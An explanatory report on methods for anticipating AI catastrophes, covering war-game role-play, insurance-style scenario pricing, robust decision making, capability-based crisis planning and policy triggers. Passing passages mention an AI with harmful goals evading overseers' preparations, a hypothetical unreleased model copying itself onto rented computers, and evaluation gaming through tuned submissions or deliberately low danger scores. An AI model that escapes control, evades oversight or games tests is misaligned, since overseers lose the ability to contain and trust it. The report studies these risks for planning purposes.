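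Players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet or Baidu. In each turn a team does two things:

- It chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, such as a treaty offer, a cyberattack or a new tax.
- It divides its AI researchers between projects on a map of future technologies. The map has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complicated environments.

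Each team chooses what to do before learning what the others have done, and can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes every team loses.

Three facilitators ran the games and afterwards listed the patterns that recurred. Companies usually raced each other and told governments that safety came first, though they often neglected it internally. Spying was widespread, and theft of AI models was among the most common events across all the games. Teams split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was rarely a single winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good endings almost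 always required rivals to cooperate, which they found hard even after signing an agreement.

These patterns are plausible, but the 43 games are far from 43 independent pieces of evidence. The facilitators designed the game, decided whether each action succeeded and how safe each AI was, compared notes between sessions, and wrote the study. They recruited players largely by word of mouth, so many players had probably read the same things about AI races. The facilitators filled in a record of events for only 17 of the games and had to rely more on memory for the rest.

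Statisticians have a simple correction for observations that resemble one another. If the outcomes of *n* games have an average correlation of *ρ*, they tell us about as much as this number of independent games:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between games is 0.3, 43 games provide about as much information as three independent ones (43 / 13.6). Nobody has measured the correlation for *Intelligence Rising*, but it is unlikely to be small because the games shared a set of rules and three facilitators.

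Even a thousand independent games would only provide evidence about how the games play out, not about what will happen in the real world. Some of the patterns follow partly from the rules, since a game with two American and two Chinese teams will tend to produce two blocs. Avin and colleagues also built in fast technological progress, partly because they could not realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, and they tell players so after each session.

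Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they designed the game mainly for teaching. But the facilitators report that running it made them much more worried about a war over AI. Repeatedly watching a war break out is the sort of vivid experience that inflated probability estimates in Tetlock's exercise. The games give them a reason to study how a losing side might decide to attack, as a single well-played session would have, but much less reason to think such an attack is likely.

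### Pricing imagined catastrophes

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim, 2024) converts five stories of disaster by 2075, including one about runaway AI, into changes in 19 indicators such as economic growth and trade. In the model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but if three to five happen together and make each other modestly worse, the economy declines towards extinction. Undheim chose the size of each shock and how strongly the shocks interact, so the result mainly shows what those choices imply.

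Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call "dark speculation", in which some people write the stories and others supply the numbers. They model it on an existing exercise under the US terrorism-insurance programme, where the government sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack and asks how much it would cost them.

In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, on a named street corner in Atlanta. It scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east over districts listed in the scenario. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

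The detail is useful here because an insurer that knows the street corner and the wind can look up which of its customers are inside the zone and add up what it would owe them. The same detail would make it harder to judge how likely the attack was, but insurers don't have to judge that in this exercise. The exercise is therefore a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues propose, because they also want underwriters, the people who price insurance, to estimate probabilities.

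Their procedure works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has not happened.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have happened.
4. The agency adds the imagined and observed risks together.
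5. It publishes the story and the estimates, and starts on another story.

Each round of role-play identifies one event that nobody had imagined. In an AI example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars one winter morning. About 5,000 people travel in those cars before the authorities close the system. The story also shows that the AI company could have watched for such requests and the police could have checked laboratories for missing chemicals. Finding these chances to intervene may be more useful than the price the underwriters put on the attack.

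To guard against both panic and complacency, Carpenter and colleagues keep the people who write disaster scenarios separate from the underwriters who judge them. A writer tries to make a disaster convincing, and an underwriter with no stake in the story can answer that it would almost never happen.

### What the model assumes

The mathematical case for the procedure compares it with an analyst who studies only catastrophes that have happened. Write *λ* for an imagined disaster's yearly frequency and *ξ* for its average cost. The analyst may notice a share *π* of the imagined risks without any formal exercise, and so leaves out an expected yearly loss of

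(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

for each of them. Suppose the observed disasters happen once every ten years and cost $200 million each, which comes to $20 million a year. Writers then imagine two more. Underwriters expect one of them every 200 years at a cost of $10 billion, and the other every 1,000 years at a cost of $40 billion.

| | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Observed disasters only | $20 million |
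| Observed disasters and a quarter of the imagined risk | $42.5 million |
| Observed disasters and all the imagined risk | $110 million |

An analyst who ignores imagined disasters will always produce a lower estimate than the underwriters, because the analyst leaves out a positive amount. But the model measures this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters are about right, the analyst has badly underestimated the danger. But if the true figure is $110 million and a gripping story leads the underwriters to expect the $10 billion disaster every 20 years, their total becomes $560 million. That is $450 million too high, while the analyst's estimate is only $90 million too low.

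Carpenter and colleagues state that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, but this example shows that it may not be. They model errors in the estimated costs but assume that these errors average out to zero. They also consider underwriters who panic, and conclude that calm ones would correct an alarming story. That conclusion holds only if underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. The opposite seems at least as likely, since the biggest disasters have the fewest precedents.

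Judging many stories could make the overestimation worse. In Tetlock's exercise the error was obvious, because probabilities for a complete set of outcomes cannot add up to 209%. Yearly losses have no such limit, so if underwriters slightly overestimate each of 500 stories, the errors add up without making the total look impossible. The agency also has to make sure that the stories don't overlap, or it will count a bomb in Atlanta again as a bomb in "a large southern city". Asking underwriters to estimate the yearly rate of all such attacks before they read any story would provide a limit for the total.

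The calculation also assumes that disasters are independent and occur at a steady average rate. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real ones are likely to cluster, as when several attackers use the same newly discovered flaw, and that damage to the power grid would spread to the banks. They think the model could accommodate this. A harder problem for AI is that publishing a scenario may change the danger it describes. Criminals could learn from it, and an AI system with harmful goals could avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although that would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

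Nobody has yet run the whole procedure for AI and checked the results, so we do not yet know whether underwriters can estimate the frequency of events with no precedent, whether separating them from the writers makes them more accurate, or how many useful stories a team would produce before it repeated itself. Carpenter and colleagues say trying the procedure is the best way to find out whether it is worthless.

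### How to test these methods

Researchers could test scenarios and role-play on a past event that surprised people at the time. They would give teams only the documents that existed a year earlier and count how many teams describe something like the event. Some teams would use scenarios or role-play, and others would spend the same number of hours listing dangers. If the success rate is 20% for listing and 40% for scenarios, about 80 teams of each kind would give the researchers a good chance of detecting the difference. They would then need to repeat the test with other surprises, because a single event might happen to suit scenarios.

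Everyone knows about the most famous surprises, so researchers would have to use obscure events or disguise them, as Green and colleagues did with their disputes. They could also give the task to an AI model trained only on text from before the event, but a method that helps the model might not help people.

Scoring should penalize long lists of scenarios, because a team can catch more dangers simply by listing more. Suppose one team writes 50 scenarios and five of them happen, while another writes 500 and ten happen. The second team found twice as many real dangers, but anyone relying on it would have had to prepare for 50 scenarios for each one that happened, compared with 10 for the first team.

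Role-play designers could more easily test the patterns that recur in their sessions. They could bring in facilitators who had no part in the design and randomly assign each session to start with fast or slow technical progress. If rivals still go to war in most sessions, the pattern at least doesn't depend on one group's rules and expectations.

Researchers can also record scenarios now and compare them with what happens later. Teams would write dated descriptions of possible AI incidents, estimate a frequency for each, and seal them. After two and five years, judges who didn't know who wrote the scenarios would match them to reported incidents. The judges would need rules for what counts as a match before they began, because a vague scenario could otherwise fit almost anything. Suppose underwriters' estimates for 200 scenarios imply 12 incidents within five years, and only two occur. If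 the estimates were right and the incidents independent, two or fewer would occur only about once in 1,900 trials, so the underwriters almost certainly set their frequencies too high.

A team would lose credit under this test if its warning led somebody to fix a flaw. Researchers could avoid this by keeping a random half of the scenarios sealed until the end, but they could hardly justify sealing one that described a flaw somebody could fix today.

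## Planning that does not rest on a single probability

Scenario writers can describe a disaster without knowing how likely it is, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Planners in defence, flood control and water supply face the same problem and have developed ways to choose a policy without first agreeing on one probability.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). People cannot foresee how a new technology will affect society, and by the time they can see the effects, so many other things depend on the technology that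 changing it is slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could anticipate smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today people know about the harm, but whole cities depend on cars.

The dilemma does not always hold, because some technologies have been successfully controlled since 1980. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, industrial democracies have managed risks well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits a pollutant that chemists have studied for decades. They have also done well with nuclear power and airlines, where a limited number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. They struggle when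 the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits all three descriptions fairly well.

Even the successes often came late. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up. According to the article, catching up like this works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. It would not be possible after an existential catastrophe.

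Waiting for a reliable forecast has its own risks. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion if engineers include it now and $20 billion once the technology is widespread. Ignoring any harm done in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the safeguard is below 5%. A government that waits is acting as if the chance were that low, even if nobody has estimated it. Waiting can still be sensible, since most feared harms never happen and early rules are often badly designed.

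Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. For example, a health service could try an AI system in ten hospitals for a year and keep the staff who did the work before.

### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making is a method for comparing policies across many possible futures. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming conflict with Britain. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. The developers of robust decision making later argued that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a simulation that could not predict the war might still have helped Britain decide which ships to send. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting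 Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, similarly describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

The method has five steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

1. List the goals, the possible policies and the uncertainties that could affect them.
2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures where a policy succeeds from those where it fails.
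4. Compare what the policies cost and achieve under those conditions.
5. Revise the policies to fix their weaknesses, and test them again.

A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Their 2012 study combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures running to 2060. Current management tended to fail the lower basin when both the long-run average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought brought average flows below 13 million. Managers can watch for those conditions without knowing how likely they are.

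The team then tested plans that started the next project on a list, such as a desalination plant, only when reservoirs or recent river flows fell below set levels. In follow-up work, such plans were more balanced across wet and dry futures than doing nothing or building everything, but they still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

### Three policies in three futures

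An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the decision. A government can carry on as before, prepare by building testing capacity and emergency powers, or pause the development of advanced AI. Each option's score in a given future combines its benefits and harms, and higher is better.

| | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
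|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50 | 100 | −100 | **55** | −100 | 110 |
| Prepare | 45 | 80 | −20 | 52.5 | −20 | **30** |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 10 | 19 | **10** | 80 |

The expected score multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds up the results. With probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, carrying on is best. A worst-case rule ignores the probabilities and picks the policy with the highest worst score, which is pausing. The third rule, minimax regret, uses

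regret = best score available in that future − the policy's score

and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If AI turns out to be fast and safe, a government that paused scores 20 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 80. Preparing never has a regret above 30, so this rule chooses it.

All three rules depend on which futures are listed. Suppose one analyst adds a future in which a rival country builds dangerous AI first, with scores of −100 for carrying on, −60 for preparing and −150 for pausing. Another analyst instead adds a boom in which AI cures most diseases, with scores of 300, 150 and 20 in the same order. To calculate the expected score, each analyst gives the new future a 10% probability and reduces the probability of slow progress by 10 percentage points.

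| Futures on the list | Expected score picks | Worst case picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | Carry on | Pause | Prepare |
| The original three without "fast and dangerous" | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| The original three and a dangerous rival | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| The original three and a boom | Carry on | Pause | Carry on |

The worst-case and regret rules still depend on judgements of likelihood, because an analyst makes one whenever they leave out a future as too far-fetched. Simulating thousands of futures doesn't remove the problem. If analysts count how often a policy succeeds, they in effect give a weight of 5% to a danger that appears in 500 of 10,000 simulations.

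The example also shows that revising a policy can reduce its largest regret. Preparing loses 20 points in the dangerous future because the government acts too late. Suppose the government adds a rule to pause if outside testers find a specified danger, and the revised policy scores 43, 75 and 0 in the original three futures. Its largest regret falls from 30 to 25. But if the warning comes late and the policy scores −25 in the dangerous future, its largest regret rises to 35, which is worse than without the rule.

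### Water for Lima

In Peru, the method changed a utility's spending plan. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the long-term plan of SEDAPAL, Lima's water utility, against uncertainty about the climate and the economy. The plan had 14 large projects costing $2.7 billion. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty campaign group, reports that about three-quarters of that investment could meet the reliability targets, which cut the cost to $2.0 billion. According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis also helped the utility win the support of regulators and budget agencies, and let it postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about climate and demand.

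This is good evidence that the method can affect a decision, but weaker evidence that the decision was right. Kalra and colleagues, who wrote the account, included a member of the utility's staff, and there was no comparison with a similar city that planned in the usual way. A smaller plan will also look like a saving until a severe drought tests it. According to *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru*, the utility's master plan had not specifically addressed how to manage future droughts.

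### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Defence planners plan for that war even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and needs preparation.

They separate policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on a date. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful in either case. Strict safety rules in the near future assume that AGI will come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it won't. Different policies should also respond to different evidence:

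- Security measures should respond to what AI can do. A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists, even if no company sells it.
- Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and changes in productivity, but governments need years to build the programmes first.

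Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects without human help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They consider annual reviews too slow if such changes could come in the late 2020s, and want officials to follow several indicators continuously, much as financial traders do.

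They also warn against tying these indicators to fixed responses. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. This caution is reasonable, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that requires only a reassessment. A government could instead require a named body to publish a decision within 30 days, while leaving it free to decide against acting.

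### Preparing for crises without ranking them

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from what a government would have to do in an emergency. They criticise the usual practice of ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the country had not prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The UK's main security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

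An August 2026 proposal has three parts. The first is a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The scenarios in each class are meant to cover the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, so that the library isn't limited to familiar stories. In an earlier American library, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

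In the second part, assessors rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. For instance, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would need the legal power to make the owner shut them down.

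The third part applies different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, and a second counts only those that would change the course of a crisis. In a pilot, most rules ranked the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries near the top. Under the second rule, the ability to mobilise institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first with 32%.

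If different rules keep producing similar rankings, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. The pilot is too small to show that they do. It covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team supplied all the ratings, at most two for each. The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

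Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their library acts as a hidden set of weights, like the list of futures in the invented example. The proposal also doesn't specify when to pay for the more expensive capabilities, but it does suggest two cheap first steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

### What makes a trigger usable

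A usable trigger is one that people outside the AI company can observe and that leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government wants emergency powers in place before AI can complete 40-hour tasks. Passing the law takes 12 months, and testers need four months to measure and publish a result. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double four times in those 16 months, so the government has to start when AI can do 2.5-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, the government can wait until AI can do tasks of about eight hours. A plan meant to avoid relying on forecasts therefore still needs a rough forecast of how fast AI is improving.

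Measures can also fail once companies have a reason to score well on them. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. In another case, researchers hid one answer option in each question of a widely used exam for AI, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. A company could instead want a low score if passing a danger threshold would delay its product. Private test questions and outside testers make both kinds of manipulation harder.

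AI could speed up AI research for months before any product shows it, and the most informative evidence may stay in the companies' internal records. The companies' figures also may not match the wording of a trigger. For example, Anthropic's figure for the share of its research led by Claude is hard to compare with a threshold of 50% "substantially automated", because a company can count the same project as led by AI or only helped by it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on standard measures and share them with regulators or a trusted group, but they expect companies to be reluctant to do this alone, for fear of attracting regulation or helping competitors.

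Someone must also be able to act on the signal. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies' published danger thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. The European Union and California already require companies to report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. However, a report helps only if the agency receiving it can contain the problem.

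### Objections and replies

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct depends on the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how common and serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy adds that if people knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer a flexible design. Croy proposes accepting that knowledge comes in degrees and making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

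Decision-makers often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. In the example with three futures, suppose the probabilities of slow progress and of fast and safe progress stay in a ratio of 5 to 4. Preparing then has a better expected score than carrying on once the chance of the dangerous future passes about 13%, and pausing becomes best above about 57%. Two people who put the danger at 20% and 50% can therefore agree to prepare. The Colorado researchers found a similar threshold. If the chance of a severe decline in the river reached about 30%, the projects on their list would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as water markets. But people who put the danger from AI at 1% and 20% would still disagree about an expensive precaution, and no rule for handling uncertainty can resolve that disagreement.

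Worst-case rules can also block large benefits. In the example, the government that pauses gives up 80 of the 100 points available if AI is fast and safe. Sarma and colleagues list harms from premature regulation, including rules that only large companies can afford to follow, limits on AI tools for defence, and research that nobody pursues. Because someone can always imagine a worse disaster, worst-case reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Minimax regret partly addresses this by counting lost benefits as well as harm, but then an imagined paradise can sway the decision too. Cooke notes that giving up on prediction also has disadvantages. In stable areas, such as electricity demand in a settled region, planners do better by optimising for the expected future.

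The most important objection for existential catastrophe is that "robust" policies may work only in mild futures. A policy that succeeds in 990 of 1,000 simulations can look robust even if everyone dies in the other ten. Sarma and colleagues concede that much of the preparation they recommend would come too late if AGI arrives within the next few years. Analysts can respond by reporting the worst futures separately. When Mengesha and colleagues did this, the capabilities that only existential scenarios required amounted to containment, meaning the power to cut off or isolate computing hardware, AI models, services already in use and the infrastructure behind them. Their result is based on seven scenarios, but it gives a government a short list whose cost it can estimate now. Those powers would still be useless if the danger arrived before they were built.
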